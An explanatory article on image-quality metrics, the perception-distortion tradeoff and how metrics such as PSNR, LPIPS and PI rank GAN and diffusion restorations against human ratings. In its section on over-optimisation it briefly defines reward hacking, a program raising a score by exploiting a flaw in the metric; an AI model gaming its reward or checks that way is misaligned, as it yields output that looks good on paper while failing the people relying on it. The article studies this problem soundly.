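# Over-optimisation of generative models against image-quality metrics

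## What image-quality metrics measure and how they are optimised

An image-quality metric is a formula or neural network that gives an image a score meant to predict how good people will find it. Developers use these scores to train image generators and choose between them, because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. But the scores and the ratings can disagree. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai et al., 2020) compared twelve methods of super-resolution, which enlarges a small image and fills in the missing detail. The method with the highest PSNR, the most widely used metric in that field, came fifth in human ratings, and the method people rated highest came eleventh on PSNR.

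Super-resolution, like denoising and deblurring, is a restoration task, in which a program recovers a clean image from a degraded one. The same gap between score and human judgement also appears in image compression and text-to-image generation. Its size depends on what the metric computes and how strongly developers optimise for it.

### Metrics that need the original

A full-reference metric compares an image with the undistorted original. Restoration researchers can use one because they usually make their own test cases by shrinking or blurring a good photograph and having the program restore it. A no-reference metric scores an image on its own, which is the only option when no original is available, as with an old family photograph or a picture generated from a prompt. Full-reference metrics strictly measure fidelity, as Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Visual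 Image Quality*, so a flawless photograph of a different scene would score very badly.

The simplest full-reference metric is mean squared error (MSE). Take the difference between each pixel value $y_i$ and its counterpart $x_i$ in the original, square it, and average over all $m$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, turned over so that higher is better. For ordinary images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, it is

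$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels. An MSE of 300 gives $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/300)$, or about 23.4 dB, and halving the error adds 3 dB.

Neither formula accounts for what the errors look like. Duanmu and colleagues altered copies of a standard test photograph by stretching the contrast, shifting the brightness, compressing the file, blurring it, adding noise, moving the picture vertically and rotating it. They adjusted each alteration until the MSE was about 300, so all seven copies have the same PSNR to within rounding. The brightness shift leaves the scene intact, while the compressed and noisy copies are plainly damaged.

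The structural similarity index (SSIM) does better on this set. It goes through small windows of the two images and compares three things in each: the average brightness $\mu$, the contrast (the standard deviation $\sigma$), and the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast are out of the way, for which the formula needs the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. The product of the three comparisons is

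$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when a denominator is close to zero. Identical windows give 1, and the score for the image is the average over windows. On the seven altered photographs SSIM runs from 0.982 for the brightness shift down to 0.427 for the rotation. The middle of the range is less reassuring. The blurred copy gets 0.792 and the copy that merely moved gets 0.637, although most viewers would presumably take the second. SSIM, like MSE, compares whatever sits at the same position in both images, so detail that is sharp but slightly out of place costs more than detail that is missing.

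Learned metrics go by way of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, took networks that other researchers had trained to recognise objects and used their internal activity as a ruler. At each layer $l$ such a network holds, for every position $(h,w)$ in the image, a list of numbers called features, which respond to edges, textures and parts of objects. Their metric, LPIPS, scales each list to unit length (written $\hat{y}$ for one image and $\hat{y}_0$ for the other), takes the difference, weights every feature, squares, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

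$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

Lower scores are better. The most common version fits only the weights $w_l$ to human data (1,472 weights for VGG, a network widely used in this field) and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

To collect the human data, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer. People spent about three seconds on each comparison. They did not fully agree with one another, which sets a ceiling for the metrics. Across the test sets, a typical person matched the others 73.9% of the time, while MSE and SSIM both matched them about 63% of the time. The recognition networks reached 67 to 69% even before anyone fitted the weights, roughly halfway between MSE and SSIM and the human ceiling.

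In that paper, retraining the whole network rather than just the weights on the human judgements improved the metric on the kinds of distortion in the training data but made it worse on the outputs of real restoration programs. A learned metric can fit its own data well and still misjudge unfamiliar images, which a program under optimisation keeps producing.

DISTS, from Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) in *Image Quality Assessment*, also uses network features. It compares their averages over the whole image as well as their layout, so replacing one patch of grass with another changes the score only slightly.

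### Metrics that need no original

The no-reference metrics that recur in restoration research are these:

- NIQE models the statistics of patches from natural photographs and measures how far an image's own patches depart from them. As Duanmu and colleagues describe it, the method rests on a simple statistical distribution and not on a trained network. Lower is better.
- PI, the perceptual index of *The 2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (2018), combines NIQE with an older learned score known as Ma: $\mathrm{PI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((10-\mathrm{Ma})+\mathrm{NIQE}\right)$. Lower is better here too.
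- MUSIQ is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that reads the image at full size and in two resized copies, the set-up that *MUSIQ* (2021) uses by default.
- MANIQA scores an image patch by patch and weights the patches before combining them. According to *MANIQA* (2022), it did best on GAN-made distortions in the no-reference track of a 2022 contest.
- CLIP-IQA measures whether an image lies closer to the words "good photo" or to the words "bad photo".

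The last of these relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar vectors. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) found that scores based on the words "good" and "bad" matched human ratings better than scores based on "high quality" and "low quality", which hints that the network may not represent quality consistently.

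CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches a text. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging captions, and people now also use it on generated images. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text, with negative values set to zero. An ugly picture can still score well if it matches the text.

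Preference scores are meant to predict how much people would like an image overall, given its prompt. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the score of that name on 136,892 comparisons from hired annotators, who ranked several images for each prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between two results, and trained PickScore on more than half a million of those choices. HPSv2 succeeds HPS, which *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes as a classifier trained on human choices among generated images.

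### How people's judgements become numbers

The older way to collect ratings is to ask viewers to grade an image and average their grades into a mean opinion score. Gu and colleagues warn that grading into five categories produces large biases when the raters lack experience, and Duanmu and colleagues add that raters tire and that the wording of the instructions changes their answers. Choosing between two images is easier, but the choices must then be converted into a scale.

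A logistic formula makes it one. Suppose image A has rating $R_A$ and image B has rating $R_B$. In the Elo system, which began as a way to rank chess players, the chance that a viewer prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each choice, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. Gu and colleagues started every image at 1,400 and used a step of 16. If A is rated 1,500 and B 1,600, A should win about 36% of the time. If A wins, it gains 16 × (1 − 0.36), or about 10 points, and B loses the same number. The ratings settled over 1.13 million judgements. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. In the benchmark at the start of this section, the best-rated method led the method with the highest PSNR by 79 points, which would give it about a 61% chance of winning on a single pair of images.

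The Bradley-Terry model is the same curve in other units:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An Elo rating multiplied by $\ln 10/400$ is a Bradley-Terry score. Elo processes the choices one at a time, while the usual Bradley-Terry method finds the scores that make all the choices jointly most probable. Preference-scoring models are also trained to make people's choices probable. For each pair in which people preferred image $x_i$ to image $x_j$ for prompt $T$, Xu and colleagues adjust the network $f$ to reduce $-\log\sigma\big(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j)\big)$. PickScore's training rule is equivalent when there is no tie.

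The formula uses only differences between scores, so a preference score has no natural zero or maximum. The data provide no direct evidence about images unlike those in the pairs, so the network has to extrapolate when it scores them.

Raters also judge different things in different datasets. In *PIPAL* they judged likeness to the original, while Pick-a-Pic users chose the picture they liked better, with no original to compare against. Both count as human-rated quality, but a restored face with beautiful invented skin could score well on preference and badly on likeness.

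To check a metric against people, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation coefficient (SRCC). They sort the same $n$ items once by score and once by human rating, and take the difference $d_i$ between each item's two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\mathrm{SRCC} = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The Spearman rank correlation coefficient (SRCC) is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. For metrics where lower is better, researchers flip the sign. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models by hand, and the CLIP similarity score put them in the order 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, 6. The squared differences add up to 14, so the SRCC is 1 − 84/210, or 0.60. ImageReward reproduced the human order exactly. Six models is a small sample, though, and the raters were the researchers themselves.

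### The generators

Early deep-learning methods for image restoration used regression, training the network to match the original as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two departures from this approach, both of which introduced models that generate plausible detail.

The first was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is in effect a learned score. Unlike the fixed metrics above, it continues to learn as the generator trains. When the generator produces images that exploit a flaw in the discriminator's scoring, those images become training examples for the discriminator, so the flaw tends not to last.

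Diffusion models came later and now dominate image generation. Developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. To make an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps (40 in Xu and colleagues' experiments). If there is a prompt, it guides every step.

### Four ways to push on a score

The most direct way to use a metric is as a training loss. The developer feeds a network degraded images, computes the metric between each output and its original, and adjusts the network's parameters to improve the score. The metric must have usable gradients, meaning the developer can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained networks this way with eleven metrics in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*.

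Developers usually introduce the score after a text-to-image model has learned to generate images from a large collection of captioned pictures. They then fine-tune the model with the score as a reward, so that its outputs score higher. Xu and colleagues did this with ImageReward, and kept some of the original training objective to stop the model from overfitting quickly.

Guidance adjusts the partly denoised image at each step to raise its score, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Early in the process, the image contains little that a metric trained on finished images can assess. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to score the model's predictions of the final image as denoising progressed. Every prediction scored low for the first 15 of 40 steps, and good and bad results became generally distinguishable only after step 30.

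Selection needs no gradients. Xu and colleagues, for example, generated 64 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Selection optimises the metric less strongly than gradients do, since it can only pick among images the generator already makes, whereas gradients can lead to images that no generator would have made by itself.

The research community also optimises for metrics when it selects among whole models. Of 26 restoration methods from 2014 to 2025 that Hu and colleagues tabulated, 25 had PSNR figures and five had a user study. If journals and reviewers favour higher PSNR, they select for methods that raise it, even if no network was trained on it. The 2018 contest that introduced PI tried to limit this kind of selection by ranking entries on PI only within three bands of pixel error, so that nobody could win a band by giving up all resemblance to the original.

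### What counts as over-optimisation

Gu and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that optimising too hard for one metric may lower the quality people perceive. To test this, let $t$ be the amount of optimisation, measured as training steps, guidance strength, or the number of images to choose from. Let $S(t)$ be the average score of the outputs and $Q(t)$ their average human-rated quality. Over-optimisation begins at the value of $t$ after which $S$ keeps rising but $Q$ falls. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in it.

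If the score $S$ and quality $Q$ are on the same scale, the metric's error is $E = S - Q$. When the score rises, quality falls if and only if the error grows by more than the score does, so a large error alone does not mean that quality is falling.

A weak correlation with human judgement does not necessarily lead to over-optimisation. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on a test where random guessing scored 56.8% (ties count for half), so it was often wrong. Yet when Kirstain and colleagues generated several images per prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore, human raters preferred it to the plain model's image in 71.4% of comparisons. The metric's mistakes reduced the gain but did not reverse it. In a middle case, the score rises while human ratings stay flat, which wastes effort but does no harm.

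A strong correlation with human ratings doesn't offer much protection against over-optimisation either. Researchers compute an SRCC on a fixed collection of images, so it describes the metric's error only on those images. An optimiser moves towards whatever scores highest, including images outside the collection that nobody has rated and on which the metric is badly wrong.

By this definition, the case of the twelve methods shows a disagreement between a metric and people, but does not yet show over-optimisation. RCAN, the network with the highest PSNR, scored 25.21 dB, against 25.17 for EDSR, an earlier network that also minimises error. RCAN's human rating in the same table was slightly higher too, at 1,455 against 1,447, so on these figures the small gain in PSNR did not make the images look worse to raters. The four methods that people preferred had lower PSNR because their developers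 had aimed at something else. Showing over-optimisation would require optimising one system harder for the metric in stages and having people rate the images at each stage.

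## Why minimising error blurs an image

A network trained to minimise pixel error tends to produce soft images, and more training does not fix this, because the input rarely determines the original. Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every sixteen, and many different photographs shrink to the same small picture. The network has to return one answer for all of them, and the answer with the lowest expected squared error is their average.

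### The best guess is an average

Given the input, a pixel at the edge of a strand of hair might be either 78 (hair) or 178 (skin), with equal probability. Guessing 128 is off by 50 either way, so the MSE is 2,500, which is a PSNR of 14.2 dB. Guessing 78 or 178 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 100 the other half, so the MSE is 5,000, or 11.1 dB. Guessing 128 therefore scores 3 dB higher, even though the original pixel cannot be 128 and the random guess always gives a value it could have.

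The same holds for any set of possibilities. Write $X$ for the true value, $y$ for the degraded input and $a$ for the guess. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-a)^2\mid y\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X\mid y) + \big(a-\mathbb{E}[X\mid y]\big)^2$$

The variance term does not depend on the guess $a$, and the other term is zero only when $a$ equals the mean. Since the MSE of an image averages over its pixels, the image that minimises expected MSE is the pixel-by-pixel average of all originals consistent with the input, weighted by their probability. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean.

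Where the originals consistent with the input agree, as in a patch of clear sky, their average looks like any of them. Where they place an edge in slightly different positions, the average has a gradual transition instead of a sharp edge. Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* using images made of 100 small tiles, each a handwritten digit or a blank. They added noise and computed the exact average for each tile. The originals were pure black and white, but the averages were blurred and grey.

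Averaging also reduces contrast. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, explain this with the standard identity that the variance of the originals equals the variance of the posterior mean plus the average uncertainty that remains given the input. Any uncertainty therefore makes the posterior mean less varied than real images. For the pixel above, the true values have a variance of 2,500 and the guess has none. Adding random noise to the output would restore the variance but make the picture worse.

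Choosing the single most probable original avoids averaging and minimises a different error, which is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. In the digit experiment, this method failed by returning more and more blank tiles as the noise increased. A tile had a 1 in 11 chance of being blank, while each particular digit image had a 1 in 59,400 chance, so blank was increasingly the most probable original.

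### Realism as a distance between distributions

Blau and Michaeli wanted to know whether some better measure of error would avoid the problem, and for that they needed a definition of looking real. They start from a test in which an observer sees either a real photograph or a program's output, with equal chance, and has to decide which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

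$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here $p_X$ is the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat X}$ is the distribution of the program's outputs, and the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. The observer can only guess if the distributions are identical, and is always right if they don't overlap.

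More generally, they define perceptual quality as $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$, where $d$ is any measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so lower values are better. The definition does not measure likeness to the original, so a program that ignored its input and returned random photographs would get a perfect score. "Realism" is perhaps a safer name than "perceptual quality", since the measure does not use human ratings.

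Their perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at each level of distortion:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X\mid Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

The minimum is over all possible restoration programs, including those that make random choices. By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and the curve is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation and most of the usual alternatives are. Both results hold for any full-reference measure of dissimilarity $\Delta$.

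Allowing more distortion only adds programs to choose from, so the best realism cannot get worse. To show convexity, we can toss a fair coin for each input to choose between the best program at distortion $D_1$ and the best at $D_2$. The distortion of this mixture is the average of the two. Its outputs follow a mixture of the two output distributions, and because $d$ is convex, the distance of that mixture from real images is at most the average of the two distances. The best program at the intermediate distortion must be at least as close to real images as this mixture.

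Convexity makes the curve steepest at the low-distortion end, so the last small gain in accuracy is the one that costs the most realism.

A curve that never rises could still be flat, which would mean there is no tradeoff. Two further theorems address this possibility. If the input leaves real uncertainty and only one program attains the lowest distortion, that program might happen to produce the right distribution, but an arbitrarily small change in the statistics of the images and inputs can make it wrong. If several programs tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them produces the wrong distribution, but another could produce the right one, in which case there would be no tradeoff. Ties are likely for metrics built on network features, which discard part of the image. Blau and Michaeli's claim that the tradeoff exists for any distortion measure is therefore best supported for metrics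 with a single optimum, such as MSE.

### What realism costs

For squared error the whole curve has a simple formula. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, turned the question round and asked for the lowest MSE at a given level of realism. They measured realism with the Wasserstein-2 distance: pair up draws from the two distributions in whatever way makes the average squared difference smallest, then take the square root. The answer is

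$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max(P^*-P,\,0)\big)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the MSE of the posterior mean and $P^*$ is its Wasserstein-2 distance from real images.

The formula follows from two facts. First, the squared error of any restored image is the unavoidable error $D^*$ plus the image's expected squared distance from the posterior mean. The output with the lowest error is therefore the one that stays as close as possible to the posterior mean while coming within $P$ of the real distribution. Second, the shortest path from the posterior mean to the real distribution has length $P^*$, so an output that stops $P$ short of the real distribution is $P^*-P$ away from the mean.

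For the pixel, $D^*$ is 2,500, and $P^*$ is 50 because every true value lies 50 from the grey guess. The formula therefore gives an error of 2,500 + 50² = 5,000 for perfect realism, which matches the error of the random guess. Freirich and colleagues also proved that a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends of the curve gives the best output for any point in between. Halfway along, the pixel becomes 103 or 153 at random. Each guess is wrong by 25 or by 75, so the MSE is 3,125, as the formula predicts for $P=25$. Closing half the gap in realism thus adds 625 to the MSE, a quarter of the increase needed to close it fully.

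Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum MSE, $D^*$. A model can achieve it by drawing the restored image at random from the originals consistent with the input, in proportion to their probability. Over many inputs, these outputs have the same distribution as real images. The true original and the restored image are two independent draws from the same set. Each has an expected squared distance of $D^*$ from the set's average, and because the draws are independent, these distances add to give an MSE of $2D^*$. Doubling the MSE lowers PSNR by about 3 dB.

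Perfect realism often requires a smaller increase in error. For example, if a signal has a normal distribution with variance 1 and the added noise also has variance 1, the posterior mean is half the input, with an MSE of 0.5. Multiplying the input by 0.71 instead gives outputs with exactly the right distribution and an MSE of 0.586, which is 17% more, or 0.7 dB. A random draw from the posterior would have an MSE of 1.0. According to Freirich and colleagues, random drawing is the best way to achieve perfect realism when the input completely determines some aspects of the image and reveals nothing about the others. The two-value pixel is one such case, but they think such cases are rare in practice.

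In compression, the encoder can see the original image, so the trade-off between error and realism also depends on the number of bits. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) proved a matching bound, that perfect realism at the same bit rate requires at most twice the MSE. The conflict disappears when there are enough bits to store the image exactly, and is worst at low bit rates, where the decoder has to guess the most.

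### The metric need not be wrong

The argument holds even if the metric has no fault. MSE ranks 128 above the random guess because 128 is closer to the true value on average. The conflict arises because a full-reference metric compares each output with one original, while the input is compatible with many. This is not reward hacking, since no network is exploiting a flaw in the metric, and refitting the metric to more human ratings would not necessarily help.

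Minimising error can lead to over-optimisation. Blau and Michaeli note that full-reference scores and human ratings can agree well for methods far from the best possible trade-off between low error and realistic images, but move in opposite directions for methods close to it. Lowering the error of a poor network may therefore improve its images for a long time before further reductions make them look worse.

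The direct remedy is to add realism to the objective. A GAN does this because its discriminator in effect estimates how far the outputs are from real images. Blau and Michaeli trained GANs on the noisy digits to minimise MSE plus $\lambda$ times the discriminator's term, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.3. As $\lambda$ rose, the outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One of these networks had the same MSE as the most-probable-original method but far better realism, so that method's poorer realism was not necessary to reach its MSE.

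### Deep features and the evidence from people

If MSE penalises misplaced detail unusually heavily, the problem might be milder for metrics that compare network features. Blau and Michaeli tested this on 16 super-resolution methods that enlarged photographs fourfold. They measured distortion with six full-reference metrics, including SSIM and a distance between VGG network features, and realism with NIQE. In every plot, no method had both low distortion and a good NIQE score, and among the methods closest to having both, those with less distortion had worse NIQE scores. They report that the tradeoff tends to be less severe for metrics that capture the content of the image, though it remained for VGG features. They judged the severity from the shape of the plots and did not quantify it.

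Later results fit that reading. Zilberstein and colleagues restored photographs of animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing. Moving their model from its most accurate setting to its most realistic one cut PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 dB but improved LPIPS, a deep-feature metric that also compares the output with the original, from 0.162 to 0.122. Deep-feature metrics do not always improve with realism, however. When Blau and Michaeli compressed digits at low bit rates and minimised a deep-feature distance directly, realism was still poor, and increasing it also increased the distance.

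The comparison of 16 methods rests on little human evidence. Blau and Michaeli collected no ratings of their own for it. They rely on the 2018 PIRM contest, in which NIQE agreed well with human opinion, and on earlier ratings that strongly favoured SRGAN, an early GAN for super-resolution. All the full-reference metrics they tried disagreed with those ratings, while the no-reference metrics agreed. But the no-reference metrics gave conflicting results for two methods that leave a crosshatch pattern, and one of those methods had a NIQE score too bad to fit on the plots. The empty corner is also weaker evidence than the theorem, because 16 methods can show what had not been achieved by then but not where the limit lies.

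### Does the distance match human judgement?

$P(D)$ describes people only as far as the chosen distance does, and Blau and Michaeli say plainly that the distance closest to human perception is an open question. The pixel shows how much depends on the choice:

| Guess | MSE | PSNR | Wasserstein-2 distance | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 128 | 2,500 | 14.2 dB | 50 | 100% |
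| 103 or 153 at random | 3,125 | 13.2 dB | 25 | 100% |
| 78 or 178 at random | 5,000 | 11.1 dB | 0 | 50% |
| Always 78 | 5,000 | 11.1 dB | 70.7 | 75% |

Moving from 128 to 103 or 153 halves the Wasserstein-2 distance to the real images. The best possible observer can still identify every output, because neither value ever occurs in a real image. People presumably fall somewhere between these two measures. They can do no better than the best observer, so a small total variation distance guarantees that they cannot tell outputs from photographs. A large distance does not mean that they can, because a shift of one grey level might be detectable by the best observer and invisible to everyone else.

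Always guessing 78 produces outputs that are each plausible, so a person rating them one at a time would have no complaint. Yet this guess is further from reality in Wasserstein-2 distance than constant grey is, because the bright value never appears. A distance between distributions depends on the whole collection of outputs, including its variety, whereas raters normally judge one image or one pair.

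Realism also leaves out likeness to the original, which is what the *PIPAL* raters were judging.

### When fidelity matters more

For some uses, a blurred image is better. The grey pixel is never wrong by more than 50, while the realistic guess is wrong by 100 half the time, and nothing in the image shows when. Blau and Michaeli say that medical imaging may need low distortion, and a doctor would understandably prefer a vague patch to a sharp, invented one.

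The right balance between low error and realism depends on the use, so several groups have built models that let users adjust it after training. The simplest method is to average the outputs of two networks, as Freirich and colleagues did with EDSR, which minimises error, and ESRGAN, a GAN. One of their blends had nearly the same error as SRGAN (a root-mean-square error of 18.15 against 18.09), and its small patches were statistically closer to those of real photographs. The researchers judged the blend visibly better, but they did not test this with raters.

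A single diffusion model can produce both low-error and natural-looking restorations. It normally adds a little random noise at each denoising step. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the scale of that noise by a number between 0 and 1. In theory, 0 leads to the posterior mean and 1 to a random draw from the originals consistent with the degraded image. In a one-dimensional test, the MSE at 1 was about twice the MSE at 0. On blurred and noisy photographs of faces, 0 gave soft but faithful results. Higher values brought out strands of hair and the corners of eyes, and at 1 the faces looked natural but differed from the originals in small details. Two rival methods changed the shapes of eyes and mouths enough to alter people's expressions.

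Zilberstein and colleagues use a flow map, a relative of the diffusion model that learns to cover many denoising steps in one jump. The user sets the length of the jump. They prove that varying this length follows the best possible curve exactly for one simple kind of normal distribution. On photographs, the method mostly behaves as expected, except when the task is to fill in a large missing box.

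The two designs aim for different kinds of realism. Wang and colleagues want the outputs for each input to be as varied as the originals consistent with it, which always doubles the MSE for normal distributions. Zilberstein and colleagues require only that the outputs look right as a collection, which is why the MSE for the normal signal above rose by just 17%.

For compression, *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) describes a decoder in which one pretrained model likewise handles a whole range of noise levels.

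Adjusting these controls can worsen both error and realism. In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first compute a low-error image, then add noise to it and let a diffusion model remove the noise. They measured realism by FID, which compares network features of a set of outputs with those of a set of real images (lower is better). In fourfold super-resolution, adding noise lowered PSNR from 25.03 to 24.49 dB but improved FID from 107.57 to 87.20. When they filled in missing pixels, the same change lowered PSNR from 28.14 to 27.22 dB and worsened FID from 61.35 to 92.23. They suggest that with so little noise in the input, the originals consistent with it resemble one another, so low error and realism become nearly the same goal. FID from 100 images is a rough measure, but the result is compatible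 with the theorem, which limits the best possible program and allows a real one to get worse on both measures.

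## How metrics rank images restored by GANs and diffusion models

The tradeoff between error and realism implies that a restored image that looks like a photograph will often score worse on a full-reference metric than a blurred one. Researchers need many human ratings of GAN outputs to measure how far each metric departs from human ratings on the output of real programs, and which metrics match those ratings more closely. Older collections of rated images had no GAN outputs, so Gu and colleagues built the PIPAL dataset, the source of the twelve-method benchmark.

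### What the PIPAL raters did

The researchers cut 250 patches of 288 by 288 pixels from high-quality photographs, choosing areas that are hard to restore, such as fur, grass, faces, buildings and text. They made 116 distorted versions of each patch, or 29,000 images. Some have ordinary damage such as noise, blur or compression, which the researchers kept mild to make them comparable with restored images. Others are the outputs of super-resolution and denoising programs, including many GANs.

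More than 500 professional annotators and volunteers rated the images. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the same work, gives the instructions. Each screen showed an original with two of its versions, and the rater clicked on the one that "differs less from the reference image". Raters had to decide quickly and pick at random if they could not tell. The 1.13 million choices come to about 78 comparisons for each version. The researchers paired versions with similar Elo ratings because simulations showed that the ratings settle faster that way.

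So the ratings measure likeness to the original, as people perceive it at a glance.

### Agreement on single images

The table gives the SRCC between each metric and the human ratings of individual images, with signs adjusted so that higher is better. One column covers networks that minimise pixel error, and the other covers GANs.

| Metric | Error-minimising networks | GANs |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.55 | 0.28 |
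| SSIM | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IFC | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DISTS | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PieAPP | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ma | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| NIQE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| PI | 0.57 | 0.02 |

Every metric does worse on GAN outputs. Among the full-reference metrics, IFC, a classical metric from 2005, declines the most. It has the highest correlation in the table on error-minimising networks, but on GAN outputs it is about as informative as SSIM. Gu and colleagues note that a 2014 benchmark of super-resolution had recommended IFC because it performed well on the methods of the time. The learned full-reference metrics (LPIPS, DISTS and PieAPP, a network trained on people's choices between distorted images) decline less, though none has a correlation above about 0.55.

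Part of the fall may come from the mix of enlargement factors. The error-minimising networks in PIPAL enlarged images by factors of two, three and four, and one of them also by eight. Most of the GANs enlarged only by four. A doubled image is much easier to restore than a quadrupled one, so the images in the first column probably span a wider range of quality, and almost any metric correlates better over a wider range. This cannot explain the whole fall, because IFC's correlation drops by 0.50 and LPIPS's by only 0.19 on the same images.

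The near-zero correlations for NIQE and PI may partly reflect differences between photographs rather than between restorations. Raters compared only versions of the same photograph, every version started at 1,400 points, and each choice raised one rating and lowered another by the same amount. The 116 versions of a patch of grass therefore average about 1,400, as do the 116 versions of a face. No-reference metrics don't give every photograph the same average score. If PI gives grass worse scores than faces however well a program restored them, and the correlation pools all 250 photographs (as it appears to in the published scatter plots), then the difference between grass and faces counts entirely as error. Gu and colleagues themselves call the direct comparison with full-reference metrics unfair because no-reference metrics do not measure similarity.

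### From single images to whole methods

Researchers mostly use metrics to compare methods, by averaging each method's scores over a test set. Here are the averages for the twelve methods, all enlarging by four, in the order of their human ratings:

| Method | Year | GAN | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | PI | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 2018 | yes | 22.51 | 0.252 | 3.22 | 1,534 |
| RankSRGAN | 2019 | yes | 22.11 | 0.276 | 2.56 | 1,518 |
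| SRGAN | 2017 | yes | 22.57 | 0.269 | 2.77 | 1,494 |
| BOE | 2018 | yes | 22.68 | 0.293 | 2.64 | 1,482 |
| RCAN | 2018 | no | 25.21 | 0.299 | 5.24 | 1,455 |
| EDSR | 2017 | no | 25.17 | 0.302 | 5.35 | 1,447 |
| TSG | 2013 | no | 23.55 | 0.357 | 6.14 | 1,387 |
| YY | 2013 | no | 23.35 | 0.357 | 5.93 | 1,368 |
| FSRCNN | 2016 | no | 24.07 | 0.328 | 6.16 | 1,367 |
| VDSR | 2016 | no | 24.13 | 0.348 | 6.33 | 1,365 |
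| SRCNN | 2014 | no | 23.93 | 0.332 | 5.98 | 1,364 |
| A+ | 2014 | no | 23.82 | 0.349 | 5.99 | 1,355 |

PSNR has a Spearman rank correlation (SRCC) of −0.58 with human ratings, compared with +0.82 for LPIPS and +0.83 for PI. The PSNR figure is 1 − (6 × 452)/1,716, where 452 is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

These figures differ sharply from those for single images. PSNR correlates positively with human ratings within each group of images, at 0.55 and 0.28, but negatively across methods, because the four GANs have the highest human ratings and some of the lowest PSNR values. Among the eight methods without a GAN, the SRCC for PSNR is +0.40. PI improves instead. It is useless for ranking single GAN images but ties for best at ranking methods. Every method restored the same 250 photographs, so any effect of content such as grass or faces on PI is the same for all methods and cancels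 out in the comparison.

But LPIPS and PI could have achieved most of their high SRCCs just by ranking the four GANs ahead of the other eight methods, without being able to tell one GAN from another. A label that recorded only whether a method used a GAN would have an SRCC of 0.82 with the human ratings in this table.

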